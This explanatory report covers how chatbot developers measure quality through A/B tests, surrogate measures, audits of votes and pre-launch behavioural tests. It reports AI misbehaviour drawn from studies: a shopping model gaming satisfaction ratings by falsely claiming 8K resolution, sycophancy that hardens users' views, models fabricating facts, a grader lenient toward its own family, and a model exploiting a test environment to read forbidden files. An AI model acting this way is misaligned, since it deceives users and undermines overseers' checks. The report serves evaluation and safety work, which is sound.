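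The researchers trained one model on the shopper's satisfaction right after the conversation and another on the shopper's satisfaction after a simulated outcome, such as learning that a television lacks the required resolution. A larger AI model played the shopper during training. The researchers also calculated the true utility of each choice. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if two suitable televisions cost $600 and $800, buying the $800 one scores 0.75.

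As training on immediate ratings continued, simulated satisfaction rose while true utility fell. In one case, the model's answer included the claim that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Liang and colleagues then randomly assigned 200 people to shop with one of the two trained models.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
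| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Like an A/B test, this experiment compares two variants, with about 100 people per model. The gap in immediate satisfaction is a third of its standard error, so the result would have been a tie in an ordinary test. The gap in true utility is more than five standard errors. True utility is also better evidence than the later satisfaction rating, because the winning model was trained on a similar rating.

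Shopping suits this method because the buyer has a clear requirement and soon learns whether the product meets it. In other tasks, users may not discover a mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier on more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

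When the classifier found signs that the harm had already happened, approval depended on the kind of harm. It was still above average if people had adopted a false belief, apparently without realising it. It was well below average if they had let the AI make a personal judgement or decide an action for them, such as sending a message it had drafted. Those low ratings are not surprising, because many of these people expressed regret, which was also one of the signs the classifier used. The study is observational and can't show how the same people would have rated a different answer, but it suggests that a delayed rating may miss harms that people never discover.

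### Effects on users

The published version of the study by Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026) adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people. Two of the experiments used imagined conflicts that an online forum had already judged. In these, sycophantic replies made people 62% and 43% more convinced that they were in the right, and 28% and 21% less willing to make amends. In the experiment with real conflicts, sycophantic replies made people 25% more convinced and 10% less willing. Neither a warm, human-like style nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to either outcome.

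No forum had judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have deserved the model's support. But random assignment made the two groups about equally deserving on average, so the difference in conviction came from the model rather than from the facts of the conflicts. The experiment can't establish which group judged itself more accurately, and it measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised.

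People seem to act on advice from AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

Ibrahim and colleagues followed users for longer, randomly assigning 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those given an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to follow the advice. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale against the neutral group's 5.70. They did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them.

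That difference is small, and the researchers had listed the measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. But an A/B test with questions only about the conversations would have shown nothing but benefits.

Novelty can also exaggerate an early lead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one model by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity. Some versions acted like a friend, and others were cool and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the friend-like versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points.

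People with the friend-like versions felt sadder when conversations ended than people with the formal versions, and this difference in attachment grew over the month instead of fading. They were also more interested in future AI companionship, but their emotional and social health was no better.

### When approval and outcome agree

Approval and outcomes often agree. In the embassy experiment by Derner and colleagues, the chatbot that people liked more also helped more of them find the building. In the shopping study, immediate satisfaction was significantly correlated with true utility for the model trained on ratings given after the outcome. Training it that way barely reduced immediate satisfaction, so its advice could be honest and still popular.

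Kirk and colleagues found that participants could tell an engaging conversation from a helpful one. Participants did not rate the friend-like versions as more helpful (a difference of 0.22 points out of 100), and this judgement stayed stable throughout the month. For 63% of participants, liking for the model and attachment to it moved in the same direction.

People's sense that AI speeds up programming is also often right. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI cut the time for artificial coding tasks by 56% and 21%. In the GitHub study, every measure of output rose, though by very different amounts.

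Researchers looking for a gap between approval and outcome also tend to choose settings where one is likely. Ibrahim and colleagues picked topics in which the user was considering something unwise, and Liang and colleagues hid the facts that shoppers needed. These experiments show that the gap can occur, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

### When a short-term measure can stand in for a long-term one

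Companies rarely want to wait months for each test, so they use a short-term measure, which statisticians call a surrogate, to predict the long-term outcome they care about. This works if the variant changes the long-term outcome only through what the surrogate captures, and if the relationship between the two is the same for both variants. A correlation in past data doesn't show that either condition holds.

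In an invented example, 60% of satisfied users finish the task they came with, compared with 30% of dissatisfied users. The current variant satisfies 70% of users, so 51% finish overall (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30%). A new variant satisfies 80%, so 54% should finish if the completion rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users stay the same.

Now suppose the new variant raises satisfaction entirely through flattery. The newly satisfied users would otherwise have been dissatisfied, and still only 30% of them finish. The true completion rate stays at 51%. Among satisfied users, it drops from 60% to about 56%, because flattery made more users satisfied without helping more of them finish. The old completion rate for satisfied users therefore no longer applies to the new variant.

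In the shopping study, users' immediate satisfaction predicted true utility for the model trained on ratings given after the outcome, but did not correlate significantly with it for the model trained on immediate satisfaction itself.

A developer can look for better surrogates by following some past tests for several months and checking which early measures predicted the later results. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, engagement ratings from the first session greatly overstated the later lead, while helpfulness ratings stayed stable. But helpfulness ratings can also mislead, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic AI scored higher on them in session after session. A surrogate that worked for changes in accuracy may fail for a change in tone. Optimising for a surrogate can also stop it from predicting the long-term outcome, so the developer should keep measuring that outcome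 for a random sample of users.

### How large the check must be

A held-out measure may show no change because the gain was not real, or because the test was too small to detect it. For a test with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of users needed per variant is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two variants' success rates. The rise in satisfaction from 70% to 80% needs 290 users per variant. The predicted rise in task completion from 51% to 54% needs about 4,340.

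A company that planned its test around satisfaction might stop at 290 users per group. If the completion rate had risen by three percentage points, a test that size would detect it only about 11% of the time. A measured difference of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points either way, so the company couldn't rule out the three-point gain or conclude that satisfied users had been fooled.

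Smaller effects take many more users to detect. Detecting a rise of 1.5 points instead of 3 takes about 17,400 users per variant. Rare harms are even harder to detect. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. If a new variant raised the rate from one to two in 1,000, a developer would need about 23,500 conversations per variant to detect the increase reliably, even with a classifier that made no mistakes.

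Better designs need smaller samples. If both variants attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose B alone succeeds on 6.5% of tasks and A alone on 3.5%. B is again three points better, but about 860 shared tasks are enough. Adjusting for difficulty also helps. Becker and colleagues had programmers forecast how long each task would take and used the forecasts to reduce noise in the results. If such forecasts correlate at 0.7 with actual times, the adjustment roughly halves the sample needed.

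The confidence interval shows whether a finding of no change is informative. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the friend-like versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small average effects over the month. The interval for METR's new recruits includes both a useful gain in speed and a noticeable loss. Before the test, a developer should decide on the smallest gain that would matter, as Zhang did with a 1.5-point margin, and then check whether the interval excludes it.

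### What held-out measures miss

A benchmark stops being held out once a developer trains on its questions or uses its scores to choose between variants. The model may then improve on the benchmark without improving elsewhere, the same problem the benchmark was meant to detect in votes. Developers can delay this by regularly writing new tasks and keeping some aside for final checks. Even a new benchmark may cover only a narrow range of work. METR notes that benchmarks tend to favour tasks that are easy to score, and there are concerns that they overstate what models can do in ordinary use.

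Many requests have no known answer, such as those for comfort, company names or help deciding whether to end a relationship. A developer that tests only mathematics and code could reject a variant that had become much better at handling them. The developer can instead measure some of the consequences, such as whether people still stand by a decision a month later, but that also depends on their values and on events the model could not control.

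OpenAI's HH version reportedly did well on return visits, but people can return because they depend on a model as well as because they value it. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants became more attached to the model while liking it less. For every 23 people given a friend-like version instead of a formal one, about one more person showed this pattern. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study, found that heavy users of social chatbots in one survey tended to be heavy users in the next. It also found that, among people who kept using them, heavier use did not predict better or worse well-being.

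A developer that counts return visits should also ask why people came back and whether they got what they needed. Fewer visits can be a good sign, because people have less reason to return if the chatbot solved their problem on the first attempt.

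## What can audits of raters, votes and behaviour find?

When a request has no known answer and no measurable outcome, votes may be the only plentiful evidence a developer has. The developer can check the quality of that evidence by having experts rejudge some of the votes and by analysing the rest to find which traits raters rewarded. It can also test both variants directly for faults that raters miss or like.

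### Rejudging a sample of votes

After an ordinary side-by-side test, the developer draws one random sample from the comparisons that variant A won and another from those that B won. Experts judge each pair again, with no time limit and with aids such as textbooks, source documents or a way to run code. They don't know which variant wrote which answer or how the original rater voted. The developer then counts how often the experts overturned each variant's wins.

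In an invented example, B wins 5,500 of 10,000 votes. The experts rejudge 200 wins from each variant and overturn 10% of A's and 30% of B's. Applied to all the votes, those rates give:

| Variant | Votes won | Wins upheld | Wins taken from the other variant | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,500 | 4,050 | 1,650 | 5,700 |
| B | 5,500 | 3,850 | 450 | 4,300 |

B's 55% becomes 43%. If w is B's original share of the votes, and a and b are the rates at which experts overturn A's and B's wins, then

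corrected share for B = w × (1 − b) + (1 − w) × a.

The standard error of the corrected share is about two percentage points, so 400 expert judgements are enough to make the reversal convincing.

If the experts had overturned 20% of each variant's wins, B would still lead with 53%. Error rates that are equal for both variants and below one half shrink a lead but can't reverse it. The raters' overall error rate is almost the same in both cases (21% and 20%), so an audit that reports only the average would miss the problem.

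### Whether expertise helps

The audit works only if the experts aren't misled by the same things as the original raters. *MedArena*, where only clinicians may vote, offers some evidence on whether they are. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on answers to their own medical questions. They gave reasons for 153 of those votes, citing depth and detail in about a third and accuracy in only about a fifth.

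Some of these comments show what expertise can add. One clinician noticed that a model had described a feature that was not in a microscope image, an error a layperson would probably have missed. Another noticed that a model had cited a paper that does not exist.

But the clinicians also seemed to respond to formatting. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 88% higher odds of winning (confidence interval 35% to 174%), while lists were associated with 33% lower odds. Winning answers were longer than losing ones (a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804), but length had no significant effect after controlling for the other features. The ratings with and without style control had a correlation of 0.96, although the top model dropped to third place when style was controlled for.

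These are only associations, but they don't suggest that medical training removes the appeal of formatting. Half of the votes took 55 seconds or less, too little time to read two answers of that length closely, though clinicians may have started reading while the text was still appearing. The researchers warn that clinicians may prefer answers that are persuasive but wrong. Nobody checked the votes against correct answers, so the error rate is unknown.

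An audit can miss a false result when the experts share the raters' weakness. If B's wrong answers are so well written that the experts in the example notice only half of the errors, they overturn 15% of B's wins instead of 30%. B's corrected share is then 51%, and the audit appears to confirm that B won the test.

*MedArena* did not vary how long clinicians had or what they could look up. A developer could test whether these matter by giving a random half of its experts more time and references, then comparing both halves on questions with known answers. The same kind of experiment could test whether it helps to have an AI critic point out possible errors before the expert decides. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic made a weaker AI judge harder to exploit, but a person might adopt the critic's opinion without checking it.

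A critic may also favour its own family of models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when the prompt named Claude as the author. The critic, like the experts, should therefore not know who wrote the answers.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

Style control adjusts only for features an analyst thought to measure. An audit of the votes can instead use software to search for features that are associated with winning. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) did this for pairs of models. GPT-4o read small batches of prompts with both models' answers and proposed traits on which they differed, such as formal versus friendly. Two AI judges then scored more pairs of answers on each trait. The researchers dropped any trait on which the judges rarely agreed or the models hardly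 differed, then tested how well the remaining traits predicted people's votes.

They applied the method to arena contests between Llama 3 70B and two models that beat it on standard benchmarks, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama's answers were funnier, more heavily formatted, richer in examples and less likely to comment on ethics. Each of these traits was associated with winning, which may help explain why Llama's arena rating was about as high as the other two models' ratings. But the traits the method discovered predicted votes no better than a list of ten traits fixed in advance. Both predicted about 60% of votes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

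In another test, Dunlap and colleagues kept only mathematics problems that both GPT-4o and a larger Llama model had solved. AI judges still preferred GPT-4o's answer 76% of the time. They tended to favour a formal tone and mathematical notation, and to mark down laboured explanations. A developer can filter human votes the same way. If one variant still leads on prompts that both got right, more correct final answers can't explain that lead.

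Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven collections of preference data with a different method:

1. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks complicated data into simpler parts, describes each difference using 32 features, of which only about four apply to any one pair.
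3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. A second model uses only that description to label 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the description if the labels match the feature significantly better than chance.
4. A regression estimates how each feature changes the chance of winning when the answers have the same length.

Only the last step uses the votes. It works like style control but leaves out the models' strengths. The table shows some results as changes in win rate.

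| Source of the votes | Feature of the answer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (ratings by annotators) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The refusal result revealed a safety problem. Where the feature was strong, one model had usually been right to refuse a toxic request, while the other had often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves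 as centrist or left-leaning. An auditor therefore has to read the conversations behind a feature before interpreting it.

### Checking that a discovered feature is real

Movva and colleagues found that their features captured about two-thirds of the predictive power of a reward model trained on the same votes. For 5,000 pairs, they also had the annotators' written explanations, which the software had not been given. An AI judge matched 60.4% of the explanations to at least one of the four features active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 features as helpful.

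In the most practical check, the researchers reversed up to 1,000 arena votes in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the altered data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no loss in overall performance. Training on those votes in their original form had therefore led the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. Recalculating the arena ratings with the reversed votes moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points, and Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places.

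Prolific tried something similar on the HUMAINE votes and failed. It showed people's choices to a language model, asked the model to explain them, and turned the explanations into features such as "cites named sources" and "commits to a recommendation". When Prolific scored the conversations again without revealing the winners, the new features made predictions 1.4 percentage points worse. Prolific concluded that the explanations were rationalisations.

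The difference probably comes from what the model was shown. If a model is told that answer A won, it can always find something to praise in A. Dunlap and colleagues and Movva and colleagues looked for differences between the answers first and used the votes only afterwards. Prolific also set a harder test by requiring its new features to improve on a predictor that already used many others. A developer should also look for differences before using the votes, then test any discovered feature on votes that weren't used to find it.

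Even a sound search leaves much unexplained. Prolific's predictions never exceeded about 66% accuracy with any method it tried. The remaining errors may reflect real preferences that the software can't detect, or people may be inconsistent. Prolific plans to have the same people judge the same comparisons twice to find out.

These searches are also weakest on factual errors. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Dunlap and colleagues compared their method's findings with a list of differences that 200 human annotators had noticed between ChatGPT's answers and people's. The method found most of the differences on the list but missed that ChatGPT may fabricate facts. No analysis of votes can detect whether raters like or dislike a trait that never varies, such as flattery that both variants share.

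### What a tie means

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that between 30% and 40% of votes in three sets of arena data were ties. Rating systems usually treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. If that were right, ties should be more common between models with similar ratings, but they were about equally common at almost every rating gap and only slightly rarer at the widest.

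Ties depended more on the question. Among 3,000 prompts, ties were 37% more likely on those GPT-4.1 rated very easy and 35% more likely on those it rated highly objective. When Tang and colleagues ignored ties in updating the models' ratings, predictions of later results, including ties, improved by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms. Dropping the same number of votes at random did not produce this gain. The improvement is small, but it suggests that a tie is weak evidence that two models are equally able.

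Ties also depend on the voter. In HUMAINE, a person's voting history helped Prolific predict whether they would call a tie, though not which model they would choose.

In an A/B test, a tie can hide an error. Suppose 1,000 people vote, B wins 345 times, A wins 305 times and 350 people call a tie. B has 53% of the decisive votes. Experts then find that in 60 of the ties A was right and B was wrong, and in 20 the reverse. If the decisive votes were sound, correcting these ties gives each variant 365 wins. The sample that experts rejudge should therefore include ties. Offering voters separate buttons for "both good", "both bad" and "can't tell" also helps.

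### Careless and coordinated votes

Random votes pull the observed win rate toward 50%. If a share c of votes is random and B's true win rate is w, the observed rate is (1 − c) × w + c/2. With 20% random votes, a true win rate of 60% appears as 58%. Careless voters do more harm if they follow a cue, such as choosing whichever answer looks tidier, because their votes then favour the same kind of answer.

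Coordinated votes have an even larger effect. If 300 of 10,000 votes come from a group that always picks variant B, and the rest split evenly between A and B, B gets 51.5% of the votes, three standard errors above a tie.

A developer can find careless voters by including a few pairs with an obvious winner, or by showing someone the same pair again with the sides swapped. Very fast votes on long answers can also be a sign of carelessness. Signs of coordination include bursts of votes for one variant and groups of new accounts that vote alike. Limiting the number of votes per person reduces the damage from both careless and coordinated voting, and recalculating the result without suspicious votes shows whether they affect it. *MedArena* verifies the licences of American clinicians, which makes fake accounts harder to create, but it does not verify credentials from other countries.

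Some methods, such as am-ELO, which Tang and colleagues mention, estimate each rater's reliability along with the models' ratings. But if reliability means agreeing with other voters, the one person who checked a false claim and voted against it will look unreliable. Comparing raters with experts or known answers avoids this.

### Testing behaviour before launch

In an audit of behaviour, the developer gives both variants the same tests for known faults, which requires no votes. To measure sycophancy, the developer can ask each question twice, first plainly and then with the user favouring a wrong answer, and count how often each variant switches from a correct answer to the user's wrong one.

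Questions with known answers can reveal both factual error and unfounded confidence, provided the developer counts refusals to guess separately. In an invented example, two variants answer 100 questions:

| Variant | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Wrong when it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| B | 65 | 30 | 5 | 86% |

B looks better on accuracy alone, but when it doesn't know something, it almost always makes up an answer. Real models can have this profile. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first for factual recall in a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have admitted ignorance. Anthropic found a similar shift in the later Mythos 5.1, which answered more questions than Mythos 5 and got more right and more wrong. Raters who dislike hedging might well vote for such a change.

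The major laboratories publish many such results. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists sycophancy, evasiveness and excessive refusal among the traits that the company's automated audit tracks. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones. Tracking both is useful because a developer who measures only sycophancy could reduce it by making the model needlessly harsh. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra's rate of invented facts was 4.2%, down from 12.2%, according to The Next Web (2026).

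Both companies try to keep some of these tests separate from training. In one set of safety tests for Astra, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used in training. Anthropic says its alignment tests don't reuse prompts or detailed scenarios from training, except where noted.

Fixed tests cover only faults that someone has already identified. To find others, the developer needs experienced testers to use both variants freely, without knowing which is new or how the vote went. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no measurement of the problem to weigh against good A/B test results. To get one, a developer can ask testers to save the conversations that bothered them and describe the fault. Other people, who don't know which variant wrote each answer, can then count how often the fault appears in a few hundred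 answers from each variant. If it is more common in the new variant, the developer has a new test. Otherwise, the worry may be unfounded.

Rare faults can escape all of this. The audit of Mythos Preview covered 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a* of the same online summary. If a fault never appeared in 2,300 independent sessions, its true rate in such sessions could still be as high as about 3/2,300, or 1 in 770. Outside testers, not Anthropic's own evaluations, found that Fable 5.1 could exploit a weakness in a test environment to read files it should not have reached, which happened in one of thousands of trials. Anthropic considers it an inherent limitation of the method that some faults are too rare for any feasible number of tests to find. OpenAI likewise added a note to the Astra card that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

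### Rules that can block a launch

A bad result protects users only if it can change the decision. OpenAI's alignment evaluations for Astra can block internal use, but the results the company highlights concern whether the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope. A model could therefore presumably pass and still flatter people.

Anthropic's September release shows that a developer may launch a model despite a worse score. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false when it judged them fairly harmless. Anthropic published the finding and released the model. The release may have been reasonable, since the model had improved in other ways, but Anthropic decided by judgement and not by applying a fixed limit.

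If a developer blocks any variant that is significantly more sycophantic than the current one, a small test will rarely block anything, because it can detect only large increases. A stricter rule would require the developer to rule out an increase of more than, say, two percentage points. If both variants are sycophantic in 10% of answers and the measured difference is zero, 500 test conversations per variant give a 95% interval of 3.7 points either way, so the new variant fails. With 2,000 per variant, the interval is 1.9 points either way, so the new variant passes. This rule gives a developer that wants to launch a reason to test thoroughly. The developer should also record who may override the rule and publish any override.

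### Estimating what the auditors missed

A developer can roughly estimate how many faults remain undiscovered by having two teams audit the same variant separately. Suppose one team finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the faults the first team found, so its 10 faults are probably about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain.

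The estimate assumes that the teams' chances of finding a fault are independent. If both teams consist of engineers who like confident, well-formatted answers, they will tend to notice and miss the same faults. The overlap will then be large and the estimate too low. Teams with different backgrounds help, especially if one includes people who have used the model for months on their own problems.

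The developer can also plant a fault, for example by training a copy of the model to agree with users slightly more often, and see whether the auditors find it. If they don't, their failure to find sycophancy in the real variant means little. But the developer can plant only faults it has already thought of, and neither the developer nor the auditors will think of a fault that experts and ordinary raters both mistake for quality.
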